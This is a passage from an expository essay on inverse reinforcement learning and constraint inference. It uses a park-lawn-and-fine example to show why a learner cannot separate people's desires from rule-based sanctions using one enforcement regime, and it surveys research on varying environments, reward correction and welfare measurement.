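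Simplicity is a poor guide within the logit model. "People dislike the grass and ignore the warden" needs one number, −3.89. "People want to cross and fear the fine more" needs two, 2 and 5.89. Both fit equally well, so a preference for fewer numbers always favours the first, which is wrong in every park where the fine deters people. The Bayesian information criterion, a common measure, penalises each extra number by half the logarithm of the sample size. It would favour the one-number explanation by about 32 to 1 after 1,000 walkers, and by 1,000 to 1 after a million. The growing confidence comes entirely from the formula, which statisticians derive for models whose numbers the data can determine, unlike the two numbers here.

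Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about a person's wants or planning that no observation can supply. They note that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally, and infer that people must share some of these assumptions. This gives the view some support. Information about the £40 fine, and about how much people hate losing £40, gives a learner good reason to doubt that the warden makes no difference. But that reason comes from knowledge of fines and people, and it counts against the shorter explanation.

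### One rule and many tastes

Comparison between people looks more promising. If thousands of drivers on a motorway slow to just under 100 km/h, hardly anyone would guess that they all happen to enjoy that speed. They have different cars, appointments and temperaments, and a speed limit explains what would otherwise be a very unlikely coincidence. The same reasoning applies to the lawn. If half of all people would like to cross it and their tastes are independent, the chance that 20 walkers in a row would all prefer the path is about one in a million. Under a strict enough rule against crossing, all 20 would almost certainly take the path.

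Tan and Ong suggest that ordinary observers reason this way, treating norms as constraints that people in the same setting share and desires as belonging to individuals. Their 200 participants judged the tray scenario and another about litter. In each, an actor breaks a possible norm, by leaving a tray on the table or dropping paper in the street. A second person is watching without the actor's knowledge, and then objects or says nothing. Some participants judged how likely various actions were given people's desires and the norm, while others judged how likely the norm and the desires were given what people did.

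Tan and Ong used the first kind of judgement to calibrate three causal models and then tried to predict the second kind. In the fully connected model, a norm affects both what people want and what they do. In the joint-effect model, it affects what they do but not what they want. In the desire-mediation model, it affects what they do only by changing what they want. Two simpler models each left out either norms or desires. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' judgements.

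| Model | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The litter results favour the fully connected model, but both of its rivals predicted the tray inferences better, even though participants' direct judgements had contradicted those rivals. A model with no norms did equally well. Tan and Ong suspect that participants thought about norms too differently for the averages to tell the models apart.

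For the lawn, the pattern of the judgements matters more than the comparison between models. When participants considered an actor who returned the tray, they became more confident both that a norm existed and that the actor wanted to return it, so compliance did not help them choose between the two explanations. Their belief in the norm fell when the actor left the tray and rose again when the onlooker objected, so the two people's behaviour then gave opposing evidence. In a park where everyone obeys, a learner never sees a violation or a reprimand. The participants also knew the norms of their own country, and many were certain of them before anyone in the story acted.

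### A taste that everyone shares

A learner that takes unanimous avoidance as proof of a rule will infer rules that don't exist. For example, nobody drinks from the puddles in the park, though no rule forbids it. The one-in-a-million calculation assumed that half of all people would like to cross the grass. If 95% of people dislike wet grass, there is a 36% chance that 20 in a row will avoid it without any rule.

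More variation between people does not remove this difficulty. Suppose that intrinsic values are spread around an average of *m* in a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and that everyone faces the same expected sanction *c*. Net values are then spread around *m* − *c* with the same standard deviation. The learner can find *s* and *m* − *c* by watching each walker many times, but it still cannot separate *m* from *c*, just as it could not separate *v* from *c* before. It can therefore learn how much people's tastes differ, but needs another source to learn where those tastes are centred. The motorway example is convincing because everyone already knows, from other roads and other countries, that drivers left to themselves choose many different speeds.

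The argument also depends on the sanction varying less between people than tastes do. A £40 fine hurts a student more than a banker, and regular visitors who know when the warden has lunch can cross then without being fined. If some people cross and others don't, they may differ in *c* rather than in taste.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* presents an algorithm that infers constraints by comparing experts with different preferences. In its main demonstration, two types of expert cross a 6-by-6 grid. One type prefers grass and the other prefers rocks, and neither can enter water. The algorithm receives 20 routes, ten from each type, with no labels showing which type produced them. It sorts the routes into groups, estimates each group's preferences, and then looks for shared constraints among the tiles that nobody visited. It correctly marked the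 water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles as forbidden because neither type of expert had happened to visit them.

The algorithm also gave water a negative weight in both groups' preferences, so it reported that the experts both could not enter the water and disliked it. This was correct in the simulation, but the routes could not have shown how strong the dislike was. The algorithm adjusts each weight until the expected time on that terrain matches the recorded time. Once it has banned every water tile, both times are zero for water and the weight stops changing. The final weight therefore depends on its starting value and how much it changed before the ban.

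Comparing the two types also helped less than one might expect. In a test with 50 randomly generated sets of routes, a version of the algorithm that treated everyone as one type scored 0.891 out of 1 for finding the forbidden tiles without adding false ones. The version with two types scored 0.907, but the scores varied between sets by far more than that difference. The algorithm found the forbidden tiles mainly because they were empty.

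*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) shows the same weakness in a richer simulation. A newcomer watches three experienced agents gather apples and clean a river, and assumes that they all follow the same norms. It judges each of 68 candidate norms by how well the norm explains departures from what a reward-seeking agent would do. When the experienced agents followed five norms, the newcomer learned 83% of them within a 300-step episode, whereas earlier methods had needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it came to believe in were real, and only 6% were real when the agents followed just one norm.

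Some of these false norms were near-duplicates of real ones, such as a rule about a slightly dirtier river. Others came from situations that never arose. For instance, the newcomer concluded that agents must not move when more than 55% of the river is dirty, but the river never got that dirty because somebody always cleaned it first. Oldenburg and Tan call these "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Another would be a rule against walking on a lawn that nobody crosses anyway, because it isn't on anyone's way to the café.

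### Knowing the rule without knowing the desire

Suppose the learner correctly concludes from comparing people that there is a fine. It can then infer something about *c*, but it is, if anything, less able to infer *v*, because the fine is a second possible reason why people stay on the path.

A simple calculation shows how much worse. Suppose a walker either likes crossing or dislikes it, and the learner thinks the two equally likely. With no fine, people who dislike crossing stay on the path 98% of the time and people who like it do so 30% of the time. When the learner sees the walker take the path, its belief that the walker dislikes crossing rises from 50% to

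0.98 / (0.98 + 0.30) = 77%.

With a fine, the figures are 99.5% and 98%. The same observation now raises the learner's belief to

0.995 / (0.995 + 0.98) = 50.4%.

If the learner also starts out thinking that a fine is as likely as not, seeing one walker on the path raises its belief in both the fine and the dislike to 61%. Tan and Ong's participants did the same with the returned tray. If the learner later becomes certain of the fine, perhaps by watching the crowd, its belief that this walker dislikes crossing drops back to 50.4%.

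People seem to make this kind of correction readily. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, ran six experiments with 1,554 participants in the United States, using stories about everyday situations. In one story, two people at a food truck can take bites from the same burrito, fetch a knife and divide it, or walk away. The model adds up how much the pair want the food, how much effort each option takes, and how uncomfortable it would be. Discomfort is the option's riskiness multiplied by (1 − *I*)^γ, where *I* is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly closeness removes the discomfort. Like an expected sanction, this social discomfort can stop people from doing what they would otherwise enjoy.

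When a couple walked away from the burrito, participants took this as strong evidence that the couple didn't want it. When two people in a formal relationship walked away, the evidence was weaker, since awkwardness could explain their choice. When people in a formal relationship did share, participants concluded that they must have wanted the food badly. The model's predictions for the experiments on desire correlated with participants' average judgements at 0.991. A version without the discomfort term made nearly the same predictions for every kind of relationship.

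A learner at the lawn has to find out both the desire and the social cost, but the experimenters always told participants one of the two. In the experiments on desire, the story stated the relationship. In the experiments on relationships, where the correlation was 0.987, the story stated how much the pair wanted the food. Chen and colleagues did ask participants to infer a second quantity in some experiments, but it was a practical matter such as how far away the knives were. The correlations also measure only how well the model predicts people's guesses. They can't show whether the guesses were right, because the characters in the stories had no real desires.

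A defender of the view might reply that 50.4% is still more than 50%, so a patient learner could eventually identify who dislikes the grass, but this works only if the learner knows exactly how many keen walkers the fine deters. With these figures, a walker who takes the path 78 times in a row under the fine provides as much evidence of dislike as one who takes it once without a fine. Suppose the learner believes the fine deters 98% of keen walkers, but the warden is a little stricter than it thinks and the true figure is 99.5%. A walker who likes crossing will then cross about five times in 1,000 walks, and the learner will conclude, at odds of about 3,600 to 1, that this person dislikes the grass.

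## The view that only a change in enforcement can decide

The explanations for the walkers' behaviour predict the same rate of crossing under today's fine, but different rates under a smaller one. People who take this view see little point in refining the learner's prior. They would wait for the fine to change, or persuade the council to change it, and see which prediction comes true.

### Halving the fine

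Suppose the council halves the fine. Suppose also, for the moment, that the fine is the whole of the expected sanction and that every walker hears about the cut at once. The three explanations from the earlier example then make different forecasts:

| Explanation | *v* | *c* | Crossing, full fine | Crossing, half fine | Crossing, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People dislike the grass and ignore the warden | −3.89 | 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
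| People don't mind either way and fear the fine | 0 | 3.89 | 2% | 12.5% | 50% |
| People want to cross and fear the fine more | 2 | 5.89 | 2% | 28% | 88% |

If 12.5% of walkers cross after the cut, only the middle row survives, and the learner can rule out every other pair of values too. Let the expected sanction be *c* in the first period and *kc* in the second, where *k* is below 1 and the learner knows it. The log-odds of crossing are *L*₁ = *v* − *c* in the first period and *L*₂ = *v* − *kc* in the second. Subtracting one from the other removes *v* and leaves *c*(1 − *k*), so

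*c* = (*L*₂ − *L*₁) / (1 − *k*) and *v* = (*L*₂ − *kL*₁) / (1 − *k*).

With *L*₁ = −3.89, *L*₂ = −1.95 and *k* = ½, this gives *c* = 3.89 and *v* = 0. The learner in effect draws a straight line through two points, one for each level of the sanction, and extends it to a sanction of zero, so it never needs data from the park without a fine.

The learner also needs less information about the fine. Under a single regime, a learner given the expected fine in pounds also needed the number of pounds in one unit of noise to find *v*. The formulas here use only the ratio of the two sanctions, which is the same in any unit.

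More data also becomes useful again. With 1,000 walkers in each period, the 95% confidence interval for *v* is about 0 ± 0.58, and it narrows as more people walk by. A smaller change in the fine requires more data. If the council cuts the fine by only a tenth, crossing rises from 2% to 2.9%, and 1,000 walkers in each period leave an interval of about ± 5.4, so the forecast crossing rate without a fine could be anywhere from under 1% to over 99%. It would take a million walkers in each period to narrow the interval to ± 0.17.

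The new fine must also be low enough that some people cross. Suppose none of 1,000 walkers crossed under the full fine and 12.5% cross under half of it. The learner has an upper limit for *L*₁ but no estimate, so it can conclude only that *v* is above about 1.9. If nobody crosses in either period, *v* could still be anything.

If a permit replaces the fine, the learner doesn't need to know a ratio, but the change in enforcement must be larger. Suppose walkers have *v* = 0 and a permit to cross on one walk in fifty. If the council raises the allowance to one in eight, they use all of it, and the learner finds out only that *v* is at least −1.95. If the council raises it to three in five, they cross on half their walks and leave the rest of the allowance unused, so the learner can infer *v* = 0 from that period alone.

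### What walkers think has changed

The *k* in the formulas is the ratio of the sanctions that walkers *perceive*, and the council's records don't contain it. Suppose the council halves the fine, but walkers have heard only vaguely about the change and act as if the sanction had fallen to three quarters of its old level. If *v* is really 0, crossing rises to about 5% instead of 12.5%. A learner that assumes *k* = ½ then calculates *v* = −1.95 and concludes that most people dislike the grass. It forecasts that 12.5% would cross without a fine, when the true figure is 50%.

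If the learner assumes *k* while walkers act on a different ratio κ, its error in *v* is *c*(*k* − κ)/(1 − *k*). The error grows with the sanction, and observing more walkers does not reduce it. Overestimating the ratio is worse than underestimating it by the same amount. If walkers correctly perceive that the fine has been halved, but the learner assumes they perceive three quarters of the original fine, it estimates *v* at 3.89 and forecasts that 98% would cross.

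A learner with no information about *k* has two equations and three unknowns. When crossing rises from 2% to 12.5%, *k* = 0 gives a *v* of −1.95, *k* = ½ gives 0 and *k* = ¾ gives 3.89. As *k* approaches 1, *v* rises without limit. The second period therefore raises the lower limit on *v* from −3.89 to −1.95 but sets no upper limit. Adding a third period doesn't solve this, since it brings one more equation and one more unknown sanction. The exception is a period in which walkers know that they face no sanction. Then *L*₂ equals *v*, and the learner needs the other period only to find *c*.

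Even without misperception, halving the fine may not halve the sanction. As Feldman pointed out, being caught can also damage people's reputations. If walkers fear the embarrassment as much as the £40, halving the fine only reduces the total sanction to three quarters of its original size, and a learner that assumes one half makes the same error as above. Risk aversion has the opposite effect, because for people who especially dread large losses, halving the fine removes more than half the sanction.

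Halving the warden's patrols avoids both problems. In Becker's model, the probability of being caught multiplies everything that follows from being caught, so halving the probability halves the expected sanction, whatever people feel about embarrassment or risk. This change affects all of *c*, but walkers may not notice it because they have to work out the frequency of patrols for themselves. The council could instead change the fine, which people would notice because it is printed on a sign, but that would affect only part of *c*.

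Trying several fines and checking that the log-odds fall on a straight line would reveal some of these errors, such as when the public notices one cut and misses the next, but it would not reveal the effect of embarrassment. If the fine and the embarrassment each account for half of *c*, the log-odds are −3.89 with the full fine, −2.92 with half and −2.43 with a quarter. These points lie on a straight line that reaches −1.95 at a fine of zero, even though *v* is 0. The learner's estimate of *v* therefore includes any part of the sanction that stays the same throughout. It also includes the reluctance of people who obey simply because there is a sign, unless the council takes down the sign too.

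### Wants that move at the same time

The formulas also assume that *v* is the same in both periods. This invariance assumption can fail for reasons unrelated to the fine. Suppose the council halves the fine just as a wet spring turns into a dry summer, and the dry grass raises *v* from 0 to 1.4. The crossing rate then rises from 2% to 37%. The learner attributes the whole increase to the lower fine and estimates *v* at 2.8, twice its summer value. With *k* = ½, the estimate doubles any change in wants between the periods.

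A second park nearby, where the fine stays the same, would help. If crossing there rises by 1.4 in log-odds over the same weeks, the learner can subtract that from the first park's rise. This works only if the weather affects both parks equally. It also doesn't correct for changes that the fine itself causes, for example if a smaller fine led people to take the rule less seriously.

Economists call an assumption like this, that a variable affects one part of a model but not another, an exclusion restriction. They rely on such restrictions when they don't know which options people had. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) concludes that they must then either restrict the model or collect richer data. She adds that researchers often choose assumptions about people's options because they want a single answer, even though the data and the model give those assumptions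 little support.

One common approach, which Barseghyan and colleagues review, assumes that some variables affect people's options but not their preferences, and that others do the reverse. Both kinds are useful. Suppose a gardener unlocks a gate in a fence for an unrecorded part of each day, and 10% of walkers cross. The gate may be open half the time, with a fifth of walkers using it when they can, or open a fifth of the time, with half of them using it. Doubling the opening hours would double the crossings under either explanation, so a learner that doesn't know the original hours gains nothing from the change. But suppose that on days with a concert on the far side of the lawn, everyone who can cross does. If 20% cross on those days, the gate is open a fifth of the time, so half of walkers use it when they can on ordinary days, and *v* is 0. This works only if the gardener keeps the same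 hours on concert days.

A concert helps with the gate because it shows how often the option exists. It wouldn't help with a fine, because raising *v* by a known amount raises *v* − *c* by the same amount under every explanation. The gate was opening and closing all along, so even in that case the learner depends on changes in enforcement, although it can't see them.

Some of the restrictions economists have used are easier to believe than others. In examples from Barseghyan and colleagues, Goeree (2008) assumes that advertising affects which computers shoppers know about but not which ones they like, and Gaynor and colleagues (2016) assume that the distance to a hospital affects whether a doctor offers it to a patient but not how much the patient wants to go there. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) treats both advertising and prices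 this way, since a higher price puts a product out of some people's reach without changing their tastes. The assumption about prices is close to the one about fines. The assumption about advertising is harder to accept, because many advertisers try to make people like the product.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far they can do without such assumptions. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) describes reliance on exclusion restrictions as "inescapable" for anyone who wants a single answer, but it also cites Crawford and colleagues (2020), who get one without those restrictions by following the same people over time. They instead assume that preferences follow the logit model, that people's options don't depend on their unobserved tastes, and that those options change over time only in certain ways. Barseghyan and colleagues make none of these assumptions and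 accept a range of possible preferences. So "only a change in enforcement can decide" is too strong a claim for all conceivable models. But when a fine enters choices only through *v* − *c*, none of these alternatives replaces a change in *c*.

### New surroundings, same reward

IRL researchers have studied a related remedy in much more detail. They keep the reward fixed, change the person's environment, and observe again how the person behaves.

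*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity of IRL into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability concerns differences that could never affect behaviour, such as measuring the reward in cents instead of dollars or adding the same bonus to every state. Experimental unidentifiability arises because one environment didn't give the agent choices that would reveal its reward. In the paper's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square *x*, and the route passes through a square *y*. The agent may value *y* or may just be passing through. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In one new maze, *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, and the agent goes to *y*.

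They then imagine an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities. Their algorithm first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states, testing up to *d*/2 pairs at once, where *d* is the number of states. In each remaining state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. By adjusting the odds, it finds the gamble that the agent considers just as good as staying, which gives the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the algorithm can run all these searches in parallel, the number of experiments grows only as log(*d*/ε), where ε is the permitted error.

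Real experimenters have fewer options. For someone limited to a fixed collection of environments, Amin and Singh propose choosing at each step the one guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards. They prove that this requires only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. They also simulated mazes on a 10-by-10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even the best of the 1,300 single-maze learners they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

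Two environments can be enough when behaviour is noisy in the way the logit model assumes. Cao and colleagues prove this with the same step that separated *v* from *c* above. In each environment, the log-probability of an action depends on its immediate reward and on the values of the states before and after it. The reward is the same in both, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it and leaves linear equations in the state values. A grid of 36 cells with four moves gives 144 equations and 72 unknown values. Cao and colleagues call the environments value-distinguishing if they differ enough for these equations to have essentially one solution. The learner can then recover the reward up to a constant. Changing the transitions can achieve this, and so can changing how much the agent discounts the future. If no reward fits both sets of behaviour, the learner knows that one of its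 assumptions is wrong.

How much the two environments differ matters in practice for the same reason that cutting the fine by a tenth was nearly useless. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are close to degenerate, small errors in the estimated behaviour can become large errors in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difference between two environments with principal angles, which extend the angle between two planes to higher dimensions. The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward changes nothing in either environment. The second smallest angle determines how well the recovered reward transfers, and a larger angle means better transfer.

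In their earlier paper on limits, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for a strong enough guarantee, a learner needs to recover the reward up to a constant. Their Theorem 4.12 concerns a learner that has observed one environment under one set of limits. The rewards consistent with those observations all predict the same behaviour in every slightly different environment and under all possible limits, including none, if and only if they all equal the true reward up to a constant. The proof shows that, however small the permitted changes to the environment, there are always two new environments that between them reveal any error other than a constant.

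Both kinds of remaining ambiguity can cause errors when the park changes. A learner that values crossing at 1.10 under the permit, when its true value is 2, makes errors as soon as the council abolishes the permit. Potential shaping causes errors when the layout changes. In the earlier shaping example, stepping onto the path earned −3 and walking on from it to the café earned 8. If the learner has stored these as the rewards for the two actions and the council then reroutes the path back to the gate, each lap appears to earn 5, and the learner expects people to walk in circles. A single environment never meets the theorem's condition if the reward can take any form and there is more than one state.

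### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations take time and money, so researchers have also asked which environments to use. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, show that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, whether people give demonstrations, comparisons or corrections. Their method therefore picks a set of environments first, then decides what feedback to collect in each.

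Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose an algorithm that repeatedly chooses which of a fixed set of environments to request a demonstration in. It starts by requesting demonstrations in each environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it calculates how much the expert's behaviour in each environment would depend on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It requests the next demonstration where this dependence is greatest, updates its estimate, and repeats.

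Villin and colleagues measure error as the reward lost by acting on the estimate in the worst environment of the set. After the initial phase, this loss falls in proportion to 1/*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *n* is the number of rounds. A larger set of environments lengthens the initial phase but doesn't change this rate. The guarantee assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how noisy the expert is.

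In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The full algorithm caught up with the faster version after about 60. The mazes it identified as useful included some that nobody could solve. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that none of the reachable squares is better than another. In another test, Villin and colleagues trained learners on a varied set of randomly generated environments and evaluated them on 1,000 new ones. The worst-case loss was 0.126 for the version without the initial phase, 0.196 for taking the environments in turn, and 0.244 for staying in one. When all the training environments revealed the same things about the reward, choosing between them brought no benefit.

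### A fine that follows the walker

All of these methods assume that the reward stays the same while the surroundings change. This is a serious limitation in the lawn case, because the learner needs the fine to change, and the fine may be part of the reward.

Suppose the council lets the gravel path become so muddy that taking it is 3 units worse for walkers than before. The log-odds of crossing the grass rise from −3.89 to −0.89, and 29% of people now cross. All three explanations predict this same rise. If the council also moved the café, dug a pond or opened a second gate, behaviour would still depend on *v* and *c* only through their difference, as long as stepping on the grass carried the same expected sanction. A learner that watched people in every possible layout would eventually know *v* − *c* perfectly. It could predict behaviour in any park with the same warden, but not what people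 would do without one.

Amin and Singh's gambles would not help it either, because they would measure exactly how bad it is to stand on the grass, including the fine. Cao and colleagues' second environment would not help either, since their proof removes the reward by subtraction and then recovers all of it, including *c*.

The modeller can avoid this problem by adding a separate state for having been caught, instead of including the expected fine in the reward for stepping on the grass. Stepping on the grass then leads to that state with some probability, and the penalty is attached to the state. Reducing the patrols now changes a transition probability but none of the rewards, and the IRL results cover changes of this kind. If the learner knows two probabilities of being caught, it can again use the formulas for *v* and *c*, where *k* is the ratio of those probabilities.

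But the patrols do have to change. If the warden is equally likely to catch people in every environment, the learner can raise the reward for grass and make being caught correspondingly worse without altering any of its predictions. Villin and colleagues prove a bound that covers this case. In environments outside the training set, part of the loss shrinks with more demonstrations. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that no training environment revealed, and it doesn't shrink no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects or how well it chooses them. Training in 100 parks with different layouts but the same warden would leave the learner with that remaining loss. If one of the parks had no warden, there would be good reason for their algorithm to send the learner there.

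The people in that park would also have to know that the warden had gone, because these results assume that the agent understands each new environment and acts accordingly. A programmer can ensure this in a simulation, but walkers who haven't heard that the warden has retired will keep to the path as before.

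## The view that no decision is needed

Many learners never have to forecast what people would do without the rule. A council may want to know how many people will use the gravel path next month, or a firm may want a delivery robot that moves through the park as walkers do. The warden will still be there in both cases, so any of the three explanations is good enough. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states the general principle that ambiguity about a reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome. People who take this view would estimate *v* − *c* as well as they can without trying to separate *v* from *c*.

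Net value is useful both for copying behaviour and, as the muddy path showed, for predicting it in new surroundings with the same warden. However, a robot that copies the walkers will cross the lawn on 2% of its trips, because in net value the fine is just a price that is sometimes worth paying. A firm that wants its robot never to break the rule has to program that in separately.

### Folding the rule into the reward

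Some engineers also prefer net value because it is easier to learn. A standard ICRL algorithm runs three nested searches. The outermost looks for a constraint that explains the expert's behaviour. For each candidate constraint, the middle search finds a multiplier, the penalty per unit of violation that makes the agent comply. For each multiplier, the innermost search finds the agent's best policy.

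*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) removes the middle search. A cost of 1 for stepping on the grass with a multiplier of 3.89 produces the same behaviour as a cost of 3.89 with a multiplier of 1, so a separate multiplier is unnecessary if the learner may scale any candidate cost up or down. The paper's Theorem 4.1 proves that the two-search problem then has the same optimum as the three-search one. Removing the search puts the equivalence between limits and charges in Proposition 3.4 to practical use.

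The result is a form of IRL in which the learner keeps a reward *r* that it already knows and learns a correction Δ*r* that makes the expert's behaviour optimal for *r* + Δ*r*. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this inverse reward correction in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A learner told that crossing the lawn is worth 2 would learn a correction of −5.89, which brings the total to the −3.89 seen earlier.

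Hugessen and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of their space. They measured how often each robot broke its constraint and how much reward it earned before doing so. Even a plain version of their method broke constraints less often than a standard ICRL algorithm on most summary statistics, and it generally earned at least as much reward. A version with three technical refinements did better on nearly every measure. It could also handle demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs broke the constraint, which Scobee and Sastry's method can't do. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods used different algorithms to train the robots and results varied a lot between runs. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that the simpler approach is competitive, but they don't claim that it always performs better.

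*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* describes how the team then tried the method on small robot cars in a model town. The known reward was for speed, and the learned correction had to account for staying in the right-hand lane. On the larger of two simulated circuits, the car with the learned correction spent nearly twice as much time in its lane as a car rewarded for speed alone. A car with a hand-designed reward kept to its lane better but hardly moved.

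Yue and colleagues also find a theoretical advantage for reward correction. They derive upper bounds on how many samples each method needs to estimate, to a given accuracy, the whole set of corrections or constraints that fit the expert's behaviour. The bound for reward correction is lower by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. That is about 11 when γ is 0.7, as in their experiments, and 10,000 when γ is 0.99, although the bounds also contain other constants that differ between the methods. The bound for ICRL is higher because the learner must estimate, for each action the expert never took, whether it would have earned more reward than what the expert did, in which case it must be forbidden. These upper bounds give an amount of data that is sufficient, and either method may need less.

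### Measuring losses without knowing tastes

Economists have found a case where a learner can go beyond prediction without deciding between two explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. Suppose a new car sells badly. Buyers may dislike it, or they may never have considered it. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, prove that we can calculate how much a tax on the car would hurt buyers without knowing which explanation is true, provided that the tax doesn't change which cars people consider.

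Bhattacharya and Martin measure the harm from a price change by compensating variation, the payment that would leave a person as well off after the change as before it. If the price of a car rises, neither someone who never considers it nor someone who considers it but would never buy it loses anything. More generally, for any model in which people overlook some options, Bhattacharya and Martin construct another in which people consider everything but find those options unattractive. The two models predict the same choices and the same compensating payments.

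To test whether a payment of, say, $5,000 is enough, they imagine offering people each option on the better of two deals: the old price without the payment, or the new price with it. The payment is enough for anyone who picks an option for which the second deal is at least as good. In their illustration, the end of a subsidy raises the price of one electric car by $3,750 and another by $7,500. If the first car instead cost $3,750 more, the second cost $5,000 more, and everyone had an extra $5,000 to spend, the share of buyers who would choose anything except the second car would equal the share for whom $5,000 is enough.

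A researcher doesn't need to know which cars were on each buyer's shortlist, but does need to know what buyers would choose at those prices and incomes. Bhattacharya and Martin take these choice probabilities as given. The prices generally differ from those both before and after the change, so an empirical study needs enough price variation to cover them, or a good argument for extrapolating.

A single enforcement regime supplies only one of the probabilities. Suppose a £4 toll replaces the warden, so that crossing the lawn has a definite price, and 2% of people cross. If the council wants to raise the toll to £6, this one figure is nearly enough. The 98% who stay on the path lose nothing and the others lose at most £2 each, so the average loss is at most 4p. But if the council wants to abolish the toll, the average gain is the area under the demand curve between £0 and £4:

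average gain = ∫₀⁴ *q*(*t*) d*t*,

where *q*(*t*) is the share of people who would cross at a toll of *t*. The learner knows only that *q*(4) is 2% and that *q* is at least as high at lower tolls. The average gain could therefore be anything from 8p to £4. The theorem spares the learner from separating "can't" from "won't", but valuing repeal still requires data from cheaper crossings.

A fence makes the problem worse, because nobody can cross it at any price. Bhattacharya and Martin extend their formula to options that appear or disappear. Under the extended formula, the loss from a new ban depends on choices people make while the option is still available. The gain from lifting a ban depends on choices they make after the option becomes available, so their behaviour while the fence is up contains no information about that gain.

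The formula also works only if people keep considering the same options as the price changes. Bhattacharya and Martin describe a population in which some people stop considering an option as soon as it costs anything at all. Their choices at every price would look the same whether they had valued it slightly or enormously. Walkers who would never think of crossing once there was any charge would cause the same problem. Even a complete demand curve wouldn't show how much they had lost.

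### Carrying a penalty to a new place

Reward correction has a weakness even when the rule stays in force. In the two-route example from Liu and colleagues, the expert passes up a short route worth 10 for a longer one worth 9. Any penalty above 1 on a forbidden point along the short route is consistent with that choice. If the penalty is 1 + η, where η is positive, the short route is worth 9 − η, which is η less than the longer route.

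Suppose the longer route's reward falls to 9 − 2η. The short route is still worth 9 − η after the penalty, which is η more, so the agent takes it and goes through the forbidden point. The expert's behaviour fits a penalty with an η of 0.01, which fails after a tiny change, just as well as one with an η of 50, which holds under almost any change.

Yue and colleagues work through a similar case on a grid of ten cells, where the goal is worth 10 and the direct route passes through a forbidden cell. With a correction of −3 on that cell, entering it is worth 1.9 in the long run and the detour 2.4, which explains why the expert goes around. They then double the value of the goal and make some moves unreliable. Entering is now worth 6.8 and the detour about 4.0, so the same correction no longer keeps the agent out.

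Their Theorem 5.3 gives general conditions for this failure, which happens when the new environment raises the long-run value of a forbidden act, relative to each alternative, by more than that alternative's original lead over it. By contrast, Lemma 5.2 shows that if an act would yield more reward than the expert's behaviour in both environments, and so must be forbidden in both, any cost function that ICRL infers under hard constraints will keep the agent from it in the new one.

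In the experiments, agents learned in four grids where the goal was worth 1, then moved to versions where it was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15 and random moves were twice as common. Agents trained with reward correction learned faster in the original grids but entered forbidden cells in the new ones. The ICRL agents stayed out and earned about as much as the expert. A simulated running robot showed the same pattern after a 10% rise in rewards and some added noise. All these tests raised the rewards, which is the kind of change most likely to outweigh a fixed penalty.

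ICRL has less of an advantage when a rule limits a total, as the permit did. In one such test, the correction kept the agent within the limit when the goal was worth up to 1.4, but failed from 1.6 upwards. The ICRL cost function worked at every value tested, up to 2, but it can fail when transitions change. Suppose that, after adjusting for discounting, the true cost of entering a cell is 1, the limit is 0.8, and the learner infers a cost of 0.85, which is enough to rule out the direct route. If the agent then moves to an environment where the direct route leads into the cell only 90% of the time, the learner calculates an expected cost of 0.765 and allows the route, although the true expected cost is 0.9, which is over the limit.

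Hugessen and colleagues argue that their simplification loses nothing in transfer. The function they learn matches the ICRL constraint except for its scale, so an engineer can reuse it as a constraint and find a new multiplier in the new environment. Yue and colleagues' experiments don't refute this argument, because they transferred the correction at its original scale. However, Liu and colleagues note that finding the right multiplier amounts to solving the constrained problem, which may take as much effort as the simplification saved.

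### Lifting the rule

A learner should apply a rule that protects people from one cliff to the next cliff, but it should drop a ban once the council repeals it. The method that is safer at the cliff can be worse at dropping the ban. In the two-route example, suppose someone reopens the forbidden point and the rewards stay at 10 and 9. An expert who had avoided the point only because of the rule would switch to the short route. A learner that had inferred a barrier would never predict the switch, and one that had inferred a penalty would predict it only after the short route had gained more than η for some unrelated reason.

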